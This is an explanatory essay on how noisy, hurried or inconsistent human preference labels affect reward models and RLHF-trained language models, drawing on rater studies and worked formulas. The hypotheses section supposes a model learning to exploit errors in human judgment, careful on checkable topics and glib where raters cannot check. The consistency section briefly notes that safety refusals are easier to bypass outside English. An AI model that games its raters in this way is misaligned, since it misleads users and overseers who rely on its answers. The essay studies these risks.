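# Do Inattentive or Inconsistent Human Raters Produce Inconsistent AI Models?

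## How human judgments train a model, and what an inconsistent model would be

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Raters (also called annotators or labellers) typically read a question with two candidate answers and mark the better one. Developers use the method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed, in 2011, to infer a machine's goal from comparisons instead of a hand-written numerical reward.

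Raters often work under time limits. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* reports that Google's contractors had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose between two chatbot answers, and that some guessed because they had no time to look anything up. Google says such ratings help it measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab said the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

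Suppose a rater in that position is comparing two answers about whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. Answer A is short and correctly warns that ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs and strain the kidneys. Answer B is three times as long and neatly laid out, but omits the warning. The rater has forty seconds left, skims both and clicks B. The question here is whether thousands of clicks like this make the finished model erratic, average out, or have some other effect.

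### From a click to a trained model

The click becomes a preference label, a record that B beat A on this question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task, and this model generates the pairs of answers that raters compare. Developers then use the labels to train a second network, the reward model, which can score any answer to any question. It is often a copy of the first model with an extra layer that outputs the score as a single number.

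The link between scores and clicks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability of choosing A is about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 raters should choose A. Equal scores give a 50–50 split, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 to 5. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward margin is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, and the reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs with a positive margin.

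So the hurried click for B raises B's score a little and lowers A's. It also affects the scores of other answers, because a single network scores every answer to every question. An adjustment that favours a long, tidy answer about ibuprofen will tend to favour other long, tidy answers too.

The Bradley–Terry formula already allows for inconsistent raters, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it can serve as a model of a noisy or unreliable one. But it covers only inconsistency that grows as two answers get closer in quality. It has no term for a rater who has stopped reading, so a careless click on an easy pair counts as evidence that the two answers were close in quality. It also can't represent circular preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. Raters may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but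 a reward model of this kind still has to rank the three in some order.

The last stage changes the language model itself, which researchers now call the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Raters don't need to read these answers. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

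For any given reward, one can work out which policy strikes the best balance:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal probability of answer y to question x is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e raised to the power of reward over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Training aims for this policy but only approximates it, because nobody can sum over every possible answer.

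The size of β strongly affects how consistent the model is. If A and B are the only possible answers, start out equally probable, and have scores of 2 and 1, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives A 73% of the time and B 27%, the same split as among the raters. With β = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and with β = 0.1 the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. A weak penalty turns a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model. If enough hurried clicks put B one point ahead instead, the policy with β = 0.1 omits the kidney warning almost every time.

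Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of two common variants of the pipeline, does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it, rearranged the ideal-policy formula so that the reward appears as β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the question. This term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, so the training rule can be written entirely in the policy's own probabilities. The rule makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and it gives extra weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks against the label. If the policy already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label on that pair therefore gets more weight than a correct label would.

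Best-of-N selection does not change the language model. The model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

### Four things that pass for rater noise

When two labels conflict, engineers tend to speak of noise, and the word covers at least four different things.

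A random slip is an error unrelated to the content of the answers. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of a tired or distracted rater who marks the claim "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one time and false another. In an extreme case, a contractor quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* admitted that they "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly". The lapse rate is the share of judgments that a rater makes at random. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so a lapse rate of 20% produces a flip rate (the share of labels that mark the wrong answer as better) of 10%. These errors don't consistently favor any kind of answer, and they tend to cancel out over many labels.

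Shortcuts can produce shared error, in which different raters make the same mistake. The rater who picked the ibuprofen answer for its length and layout was careless, but the choice was not random. Another rater under the same time pressure would quite likely make the same choice for the same reason, so further labels would repeat the mistake instead of diluting it. Asking a chatbot which answer is better would be a similar shortcut, and contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their work for using AI in this way. The contractor above also had a habit of picking the worst output on purpose. That is closer to sabotage than to haste, but it also pushes the labels in one direction, because it flips every label it touches, while random clicking flips only half.

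One rater's scores may also change over time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a person who scored the same exchange ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Fatigue or a shift in what the person was looking for could produce such jumps. For contested questions, Ghafouri and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because people often form a judgment on the spot from whatever seems salient, and because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

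Such changes need not be random either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) followed one person who labelled the same ancient texts several times, months apart. The disagreements were not concentrated in a few hard passages. When the person changed a label in one text, the new label matched that of a neighbouring passage 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This result comes from one person and one text (the other two had too few cases to tell), so it proves little about raters in general, but it is a reason not to assume that every changed label is random noise.

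Raters who are all paying attention can also disagree consistently. In another example from Chew and colleagues, one rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for cases like this, where raters give their best judgment and several labels are plausible, and reserves "error" for things like attention slips. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two preference datasets.

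If every rater had unlimited time and a good night's sleep, slips would be rare and raters would have little reason to take shortcuts. Each rater's judgments would also change less, though probably not stop changing altogether. The two people who disagree about "You're being ridiculous" would still disagree, because inattention isn't the cause of their disagreement.

In real data the kinds of error are hard to separate, partly because the answer depends on what counts as the truth. Chew and colleagues analysed 500 items from a reasoning task that four people had labelled and then reviewed two months later. When "error" meant a departure from the consensus, items varied more (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the statistical model's scale) than raters did (0.30). When "error" meant that raters later rejected their own label and explanation, the variation between items fell to 0.05 and the variation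 between raters rose to 1.19. The same labels can therefore suggest either reliable raters facing hard questions or raters who differ widely in how far they stand by their own judgment. The 1.19 figure is rough because there were only four raters, and the task was logical inference, not the comparison of chatbot answers.

### What a fragmented model would look like

"Inconsistent" is no clearer when applied to a model. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradicted each other. They settled on behavioural consistency, which concerns only what a model does. Calling a model fragmented in this sense means that it has low behavioural consistency in some stated respect, and implies nothing about an inner life. Four such respects can be measured.

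The simplest test of a model's consistency is to ask it the same question many times and count how often the answer changes. The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how freely the model samples improbable words. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can create inconsistency by making the model produce words it would normally avoid. Some variation is also intended, since a policy is a set of probabilities and a user who asks for ten birthday party ideas wants ten different ones.

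Rewording the question is a stricter test. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, then reworded the question without changing its meaning and asked again. They compared the probabilities the model gave each answer, on a scale where 0 means no change and about 0.46 means a complete switch from support to opposition. They also gave people a similar test, and the large models were at least as consistent as the human participants.

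A model can also behave consistently within each setting but differently across settings. Moore and colleagues compared multiple-choice with open-ended answers, and English with Chinese, German and Japanese. Novikova and colleagues review some studies that found safety refusals easier to bypass outside English, and political positions that changed with the language of the question. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compares how a model applies a rule when it produces an example and when it evaluates one. The user can count as a setting too, if the model gives one person a firm answer and another a flattering one.

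The last sense of inconsistency is having preferences that contradict each other. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking fits its choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and carry out the chosen one, and counted how often three options formed such a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles. Several models also strongly favoured options in one position on the page, which can create a cycle solely because of the order in which the options appear.

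Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) controlled for this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by holding order and wording fixed, and the contradictions remained in all seven models they tested. In one case, a model had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete. In many cases, a mixture of several coherent rankings predicted the choices better than one noisy ranking. The researchers suggest that these rankings might come partly from feedback by many raters with different values, and partly from the millions of authors whose text the model first learned from. They did not test either explanation, and they say only that models behave *as if* they held several rankings. Raters' values cannot be the only cause, since more than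 one ranking was needed to predict four of the seven models' answers even when they compared the populations of American cities.

A model can pass some of the four tests and fail others. For example, a model that always chooses the option printed first will pass a test of repetition but fail when someone swaps the options. A model can also pass all four tests and still be wrong about ibuprofen every time.

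### Four hypotheses

A model may inherit its raters' inconsistency, giving varied answers because the labels varied. This could happen as in the case of β = 1 above, where the policy reproduces the raters' 73-to-27 split. If models do inherit inconsistency, those that learn from more erratic raters should change their answers more often when someone repeats a question.

A second hypothesis is that the errors average out. Because the reward model fits one set of scores to many labels, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the trained model ends up more consistent than any of its raters. On this view, careless rating wastes labels, and buying more labels makes up for it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this as a common defence of current practice, and they dispute it.

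Rater errors might instead point the same way, so that they don't cancel and the model learns them as stable traits. If raters favor long, confident answers over short, correct ones, the model learns to favor them too, and does so reliably. Such a model would do well on every test of consistency, and the problem would show only when someone checked its answers against the facts. Even erratic raters may lean in one direction. In one dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half did.

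The remaining hypothesis is that the model learns to behave differently in different situations. A reward model scores an answer in relation to its question, so it can learn careful judgment on topics raters can check and shortcuts on topics they cannot. The policy might then be exact about arithmetic but glib about drug interactions. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a related worry, that a learner may learn to exploit errors in human judgment. Testing for this kind of inconsistency would require comparing behaviour across settings, because repeating or rewording a question would not reveal it.

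These can occur together, since a model might average out raters' slips and still learn a shortcut. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on labels from attentive and inattentive raters and measure how consistently each behaves. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence has to come from the separate links between the rater and the finished model.

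## How attentive and stable raters are

Researchers usually cannot watch raters at work, so they look for signs of attention in the labels. They use two measures, which are simple to compute but easy to misread: how often different people give the same label to the same item, and how often one person gives the same label when shown the item again.

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is a public set of about 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each marked with a rater's choice. Several of the studies below reuse it. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Such low agreement does not by itself show that the raters were barely reading.

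### What 63% agreement can mean

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that two people each get it wrong with probability e, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 63% then means e is about 0.25. If lapses caused all of these errors, the lapse rate would be twice e, so each person would be clicking at random on about half the pairs.

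Now suppose that raters make no careless mistakes, but that on every pair of answers three quarters of them sincerely prefer one and a quarter prefer the other. Two raters picked at random will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², which is again about 63%, so this level of agreement can occur without any carelessness.

Asking people a second time would separate the two cases. The sincere dissenters would repeat their choices every time, while the error-prone raters would match their own earlier choices only 63% of the time. But this test can't distinguish error-prone raters from careful raters with weak preferences. Someone who finds two responses nearly equal may choose A three times out of four, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as a real but weak preference. That rater would also match their earlier choices about 63% of the time.

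High self-agreement doesn't prove that a rater is careful either. A rater who always clicks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues say no repetition test can detect that kind of misunderstanding.

### The same answers in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same people judge the same answers twice. They took 720 items from HH-RLHF and recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course. In one round, an annotator saw a single answer and scored it from 1 to 5. In the other, the annotator saw both answers and picked the better one or called a tie. The rounds took place at different times, with the items in a new order.

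Two annotators who compared the same pair directly made the same choice 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted each annotator's scores into a choice, which matched that annotator's own direct choice 60% of the time. Annotators therefore agreed with themselves across the two formats about as often as they agreed with each other in direct comparisons.

Many of the mismatches involve ties, so they are less serious than they sound. A person with a slight preference for A may reasonably score both answers 4 out of 5. When only outright reversals are counted, annotators contradicted themselves on 12% of items and one another on 19%. People were therefore somewhat more consistent with themselves than with others, but the gap is smaller than one would expect if stable personal taste explained most of the disagreement.

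Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the question format than on the item. That may be right, but random slips would also cause disagreement on different items each time, and their data are consistent with both explanations.

An earlier comparison, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), reported a more alarming headline figure. It collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two conflicted in 59.4% of cases. Again, most of the conflicts (45% of all pairs) were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. In 14.2% of pairs, the two formats named opposite winners. Among pairs where both formats named a winner, they still disagreed about a third of the time.

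Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and the choices independently, and not necessarily from the same people, so their figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between raters. Raters disagreed often. A fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

Conflicts were more common when the two answers were close in quality, and the raters' explanations suggest that the rating format changed what they looked for. In one case, both groups had evidently read a dense answer but judged it differently. The people making a direct choice preferred it to an answer they found dull, while the people giving scores marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

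The rating format also affected which of two systems looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both supplied by an AI judge, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human evaluators then compared the results with a reference model's answers. When they chose directly between answers, the system trained on choices beat the unassisted model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on scores beat it by 5.3. When they gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. The system trained on choices was therefore clearly ahead under one format, but there was almost no difference under the other, even though nobody had rated carelessly.

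### Answers with no settled opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political survey question months apart gave effectively random answers. He concluded that they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues use his term, non-attitude, for a rating from someone who has no view but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

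A constructed preference is the kind of on-the-spot judgment described earlier. In the standard example, people make different medical choices when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. A constructed preference may change with the wording, but unlike a non-attitude, it carries some information because it reflects considerations the person cares about.

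Neither is the same as inattention, because a rater can read every word of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and still not know whether it deserves 50 or 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inattention and inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for answers from language models, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests are. Because PluriHarms raters never saw the same request twice, and PRISM raters did so only incidentally, the researchers used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

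The PRISM rate deserves little weight. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same answer as well as the same prompt, and a careful rater may well score two different answers differently. The rate was 54.9% in a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold but a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool probably includes many different answers to a single prompt. The reliable evidence is 44 cases in which one person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 on one occasion and 15 on another.

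The researchers sorted these 44 cases by hand, classing 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like failures of the rating process. In one of these, an answer that just repeated the user's question received 47 once and 1 another time, presumably because the rater hadn't read it when giving the 47. In the last case, the rater seemed to have a real view that had not yet settled.

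This sorting can't show how much inattention there was. The researchers identified non-attitudes partly by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so two very different scores for a greeting would count as a non-attitude almost by definition. A bored rater moving the slider at random would leave the same record.

The PluriHarms data allow a better test, because they include three pairs of requests that one researcher judged to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

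The averages for these three pairs are more revealing than the extreme cases:

| Request, in two wordings | Raters who moved more than 30 points | Average harm score, first and second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| How to reverse-engineer an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| How to defeat a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

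On the security question, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores drastically, but the average moved by only about one point because the changes cancelled out. On the reactor question, a similar share of raters changed their scores, but the average fell by 15 points. More raters would help with the first kind of instability but not the second, because there the wording shifted scores in the same direction.

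Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change a group's verdict. They measured each rater's inconsistency by how much the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that rater's own scores. They simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

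The 18.6% figure applies only to PluriHarms and should be read with caution. In the appendix, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the panel came from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when it came from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. It also doesn't report what happens when a random half of the raters is removed. With panels of five, some close verdicts would flip even then.

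The measure also has a problem, because requests within a theme are not equally harmful. Asking how a school records grades is milder than asking which personal details it holds on its pupils, and raters scored the second request 23 points higher on average. A rater who makes that distinction will show more variation within the theme than one who scores both requests the same, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been more discriminating. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but they do not show that the filtered panel was right.

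The raters' inconsistency scores varied smoothly rather than falling into two clusters, one of good raters and one of bad. Age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the variation. If careless people were a small, distinct group, one would expect a clearer divide.

### Raters who do not notice a swapped choice

A more direct way to test how firmly people hold their judgments is to secretly switch their answers and see whether they notice. They often don't, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, published by Petter Johansson and colleagues in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

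Wu adapted this to the rating of chatbot answers. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and admitted only fluent English speakers whose earlier work had an approval rate of at least 95%. Each person judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a new page with only one of the two answers, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

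Each of the 50 participants had four of their chosen answers swapped for the rival answers. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 participants objected to none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people associated Lucifer with Venus, the bright "star" of the morning sky. The page then showed the rival answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it for providing "specific and accurate information".

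The experiment can't show that 91% of ratings are careless, because participants made their choices before the swap and could have chosen carefully but still not reported it. They may have forgotten within seconds which of two unfamiliar paragraphs was which, trusted the page more than their memory, or seen no point in arguing with a website.

The justifications support this more cautious reading. In 34.5% of swapped trials, participants didn't object to the swap but gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, such as praising details about Columbus that the displayed answer did not contain. These participants had read the first answer and remembered some of it. In 21% of trials, the reasons fitted the substituted answer, as in the Lucifer case. In another 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). It is reasonable to suspect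 low effort in these cases, but the justifications don't establish it.

The 91% may also somewhat overstate blindness to the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed answer was not the one they had picked, so criticising that answer did not count. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have given them the idea.

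Wu argues that silent detection makes no difference, since a rater who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label behind. That is true when a label has been corrupted, but in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the answers, and the software records the rater's actual click. The finding matters more for accidental mistakes such as misclicks, which raters will probably not catch when a later page shows them the wrong choice. Asking for written reasons may not expose these mistakes either, because the justifications in undetected swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as much time. Professional raters might do better, since their screens often keep both answers in view.

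In the same experiment, Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. By the formula above, that rate would fit raters who each err on a third of pairs, or attentive people who split about two to one. Either way, a single label from this dataset only weakly predicts what another person will prefer. The agreement rate doesn't measure how stable each person's choices are, because Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

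### Long projects and short deadlines

Raters' attention may also fade over a project, and timestamps help detect this. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. All three were native speakers. The task differs from comparing chatbot answers, but the data include the time each student submitted each label, which few preference datasets record.

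The students' agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. With five possible labels, this means two students chose the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, so harder material is an unlikely explanation, although length is a crude measure of difficulty.

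Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for long runs of the same label, which they call autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two students and weak for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mostly in the batches where agreement was falling.

This is consistent with tired students repeatedly clicking "neutral", but the average run length grows only slightly. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Randomly shuffled labels in those proportions would have an average run of about 1.6. A batch with a few more negative tweets than usual would raise the average even if the students stayed attentive. The long runs are better evidence than the average, but they would be more convincing if compared with what chance would produce.

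Labeling speed was a poor sign of carelessness. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came before agreement fell sharply. The three students also took just as long to label the tweets they all agreed on as the ones they didn't.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same moment have similar energy and judge borderline cases similarly. They also point out that the later batches coincided with assignment deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days, so it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue.

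Three students who label the same tweet in the same minute and almost never disagree may be sitting in the same room and talking. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, and nothing in the published data shows that they conferred. Still, near-perfect agreement doesn't prove that raters paid attention independently, just as poor agreement doesn't prove that they didn't.

These students also set their own pace, so their results don't show that deadlines are harmless for contractors, some of whom, as noted earlier, have had as little as 60 seconds to compare two chatbot answers. Nine seconds may be enough for a tweet, but a minute is too short to check two long answers about drug interactions. A proper test would give similar raters the same pairs under different time limits.

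The evidence for the worst behaviour is mostly personal accounts. The contractor who admitted to clicking at random and the contractors who lost work for using chatbots show that these things happen in commercial projects, but a handful of cases can't show how often. Label statistics can also miss such raters, because someone who pastes every question into a chatbot may produce fast, varied and highly consistent labels. Timestamps don't show whether a rater spent the time reading or watching television.

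### How large the published rates are

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates from several projects. The rates for human choices on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, range from 19% to 37%. The ranges for AI judges and reward models are similar. The table compares the human range with the results above. "Reversals" excludes cases in which one side was a tie.

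| Study | What people judged | Share that differed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Pairs of chatbot answers | 43.9% | The existing label in HH-RLHF |
| Bansal and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | 37.3%, with some ties counting half | The majority of three other raters |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Pairs of chatbot answers | 41%; reversals 19% | A second rater's choice |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Pairs of chatbot answers | 40%; reversals 12% | The same rater's scores |
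| Bansal and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot answers | 59.4%; reversals 14.2% | Separately collected scores |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Harmfulness of requests | 16.7%, by more than 30 points | The same rater's score for a rewording |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Sentiment of tweets | About 6% at first, 32% at the end | The other raters' labels |
| Gao and colleagues | Answers to MT-Bench questions | 19–37% | Choices treated as correct, such as experts' |

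These figures don't give a flip rate directly, because that depends on how much of the disagreement is error. If error caused all of the 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF, each rater would be wrong on about 25% of pairs. By the estimate mentioned earlier, pure error caused fewer than a quarter of disagreements in two other preference datasets. If that share held in HH-RLHF, the flip rate would be at most about 5%. Wu puts the existing noise in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, which lies between these two rates, but does not show the calculation. Inattention can account for only part of the true rate, since attentive raters can also misunderstand an answer or believe a false one.

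## What a reward model learns from careless labels

On the evidence so far, the flip rate in a dataset such as HH-RLHF could be anywhere from under 5% to about 25%. The effect of those flips on a reward model depends first on whether they are random. If they are, a short calculation gives the effect on the model's scores. That calculation doesn't apply to errors that raters share, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

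### The order survives, but the gap shrinks

Take the two answers about ibuprofen again, and suppose that a share p of attentive raters would choose answer A, the one with the kidney warning. Random slips then flip a share η of all labels. A label naming A can now come about in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)p, or the rater prefers B and the label is wrong, which has probability η(1 − p). Together these give the share of labels that name A:

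q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η

If 90% of raters prefer A and the flip rate is 10%, then 82% of the labels name A. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to the majority:

q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

The factor 1 − 2η is positive whenever the flip rate η is below one half, so the answer most people prefer still gets most of the labels. At exactly one half, the labels for every pair split evenly and carry no information about preferences. Above one half, the reward model would learn the reverse of people's preferences.

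Careless labels change the reward model's scores even when they leave the order of the responses intact. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula converts the share q of labels that favor a response into a score gap of ln(q / (1 − q)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the share falls from 90% to 82%, the gap shrinks from about 2.20 to 1.52. The table shows the same calculation for a weak, a clear and a near-unanimous preference.

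| Raters who prefer A | Gap with no flips | Labels for A, 10% flips | Gap | Labels for A, 25% flips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.32 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 82% | 1.52 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 89.2% | 2.11 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

When 10% of labels are flipped, the weak preference loses a fifth of its gap and the near-unanimous one loses more than half. Clear differences shrink most because no answer can be preferred in more than 90% of labels if a tenth of them are wrong, and 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.20. With clean labels, a reward model could learn that one bad answer is much worse than another that almost everybody also rejects, but with 10% flips, both end up about two points below the good answer.

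If careless labels shrank every gap between reward scores by the same proportion, a developer could lower β, the strength of the penalty in reinforcement learning, and end up with the same policy. But no single value of β can correct for gaps that shrink by different proportions.

A real reward model can't fit the compressed gaps exactly, because the gaps between its scores have to add up. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. If 10% of the labels are then flipped, each gap is 1.52, which puts A about 3.03 above C. But the labels that compare A directly with C imply a gap of only 2.09, so training produces a compromise between the two.

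### The cost in extra labels

A smaller majority is harder to tell from a tie. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. With n labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so with 100 labels, 60% is two standard errors above an even split. At a flip rate of 25%, A's expected share falls to 55%, and the same confidence takes 400 labels. At 40%, it falls to 52%, and the same confidence takes 2,500 labels.

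The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the flip rate. Compared with no flips, a rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many labels, 25% requires 4 times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many. The rule is most accurate for weak preferences. Strong preferences require a larger multiple, but they need far fewer labels to begin with.

The rule has a square because the developer doesn't know which labels are bad. A flip rate of 25% means random clicks on half the pairs. If the developer could find and delete those clicks, collecting twice as many labels would make up the loss. Because they are mixed in with the good ones, it takes four times as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that training rules that correct for a known flip rate divide by the same factor, 1 − 2η, so they fail at a flip rate of one half, where the factor is zero.

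Developers rarely collect even ten labels on the same pair of responses, so the reward model has to average out labeling errors across different pairs. Careful labels on other medical questions can outweigh a hurried label on a question about ibuprofen, but only if the model has learned what those questions have in common. This averaging helps little on topics with few labels.

Random flips also make the outcome depend more on luck. In simulations with a known reward, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons led to more regret, which is the reward lost by relying on the learned scores instead of the true ones. The results also varied more, so two developers with equally careless raters could get reward models of quite different quality.

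### Allowing for raters who lapse

One remedy is to tell the reward model in advance that raters sometimes click at random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this when they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to respond. The researchers assumed a 10% chance that any response was random. That is a lapse rate of 10% and a flip rate of 5%, which changes the Bradley–Terry formula to:

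P(a rater prefers A to B) = 0.9 · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Their reason was that people make mistakes at a constant rate, which doesn't fall to zero as the difference between two clips becomes extreme. Under the plain formula, the error rate does approach zero, so a rater comparing two clips 10 points apart would pick the worse one only about once in 22,000 tries. Anyone who compares clips for hours will misclick more often than that.

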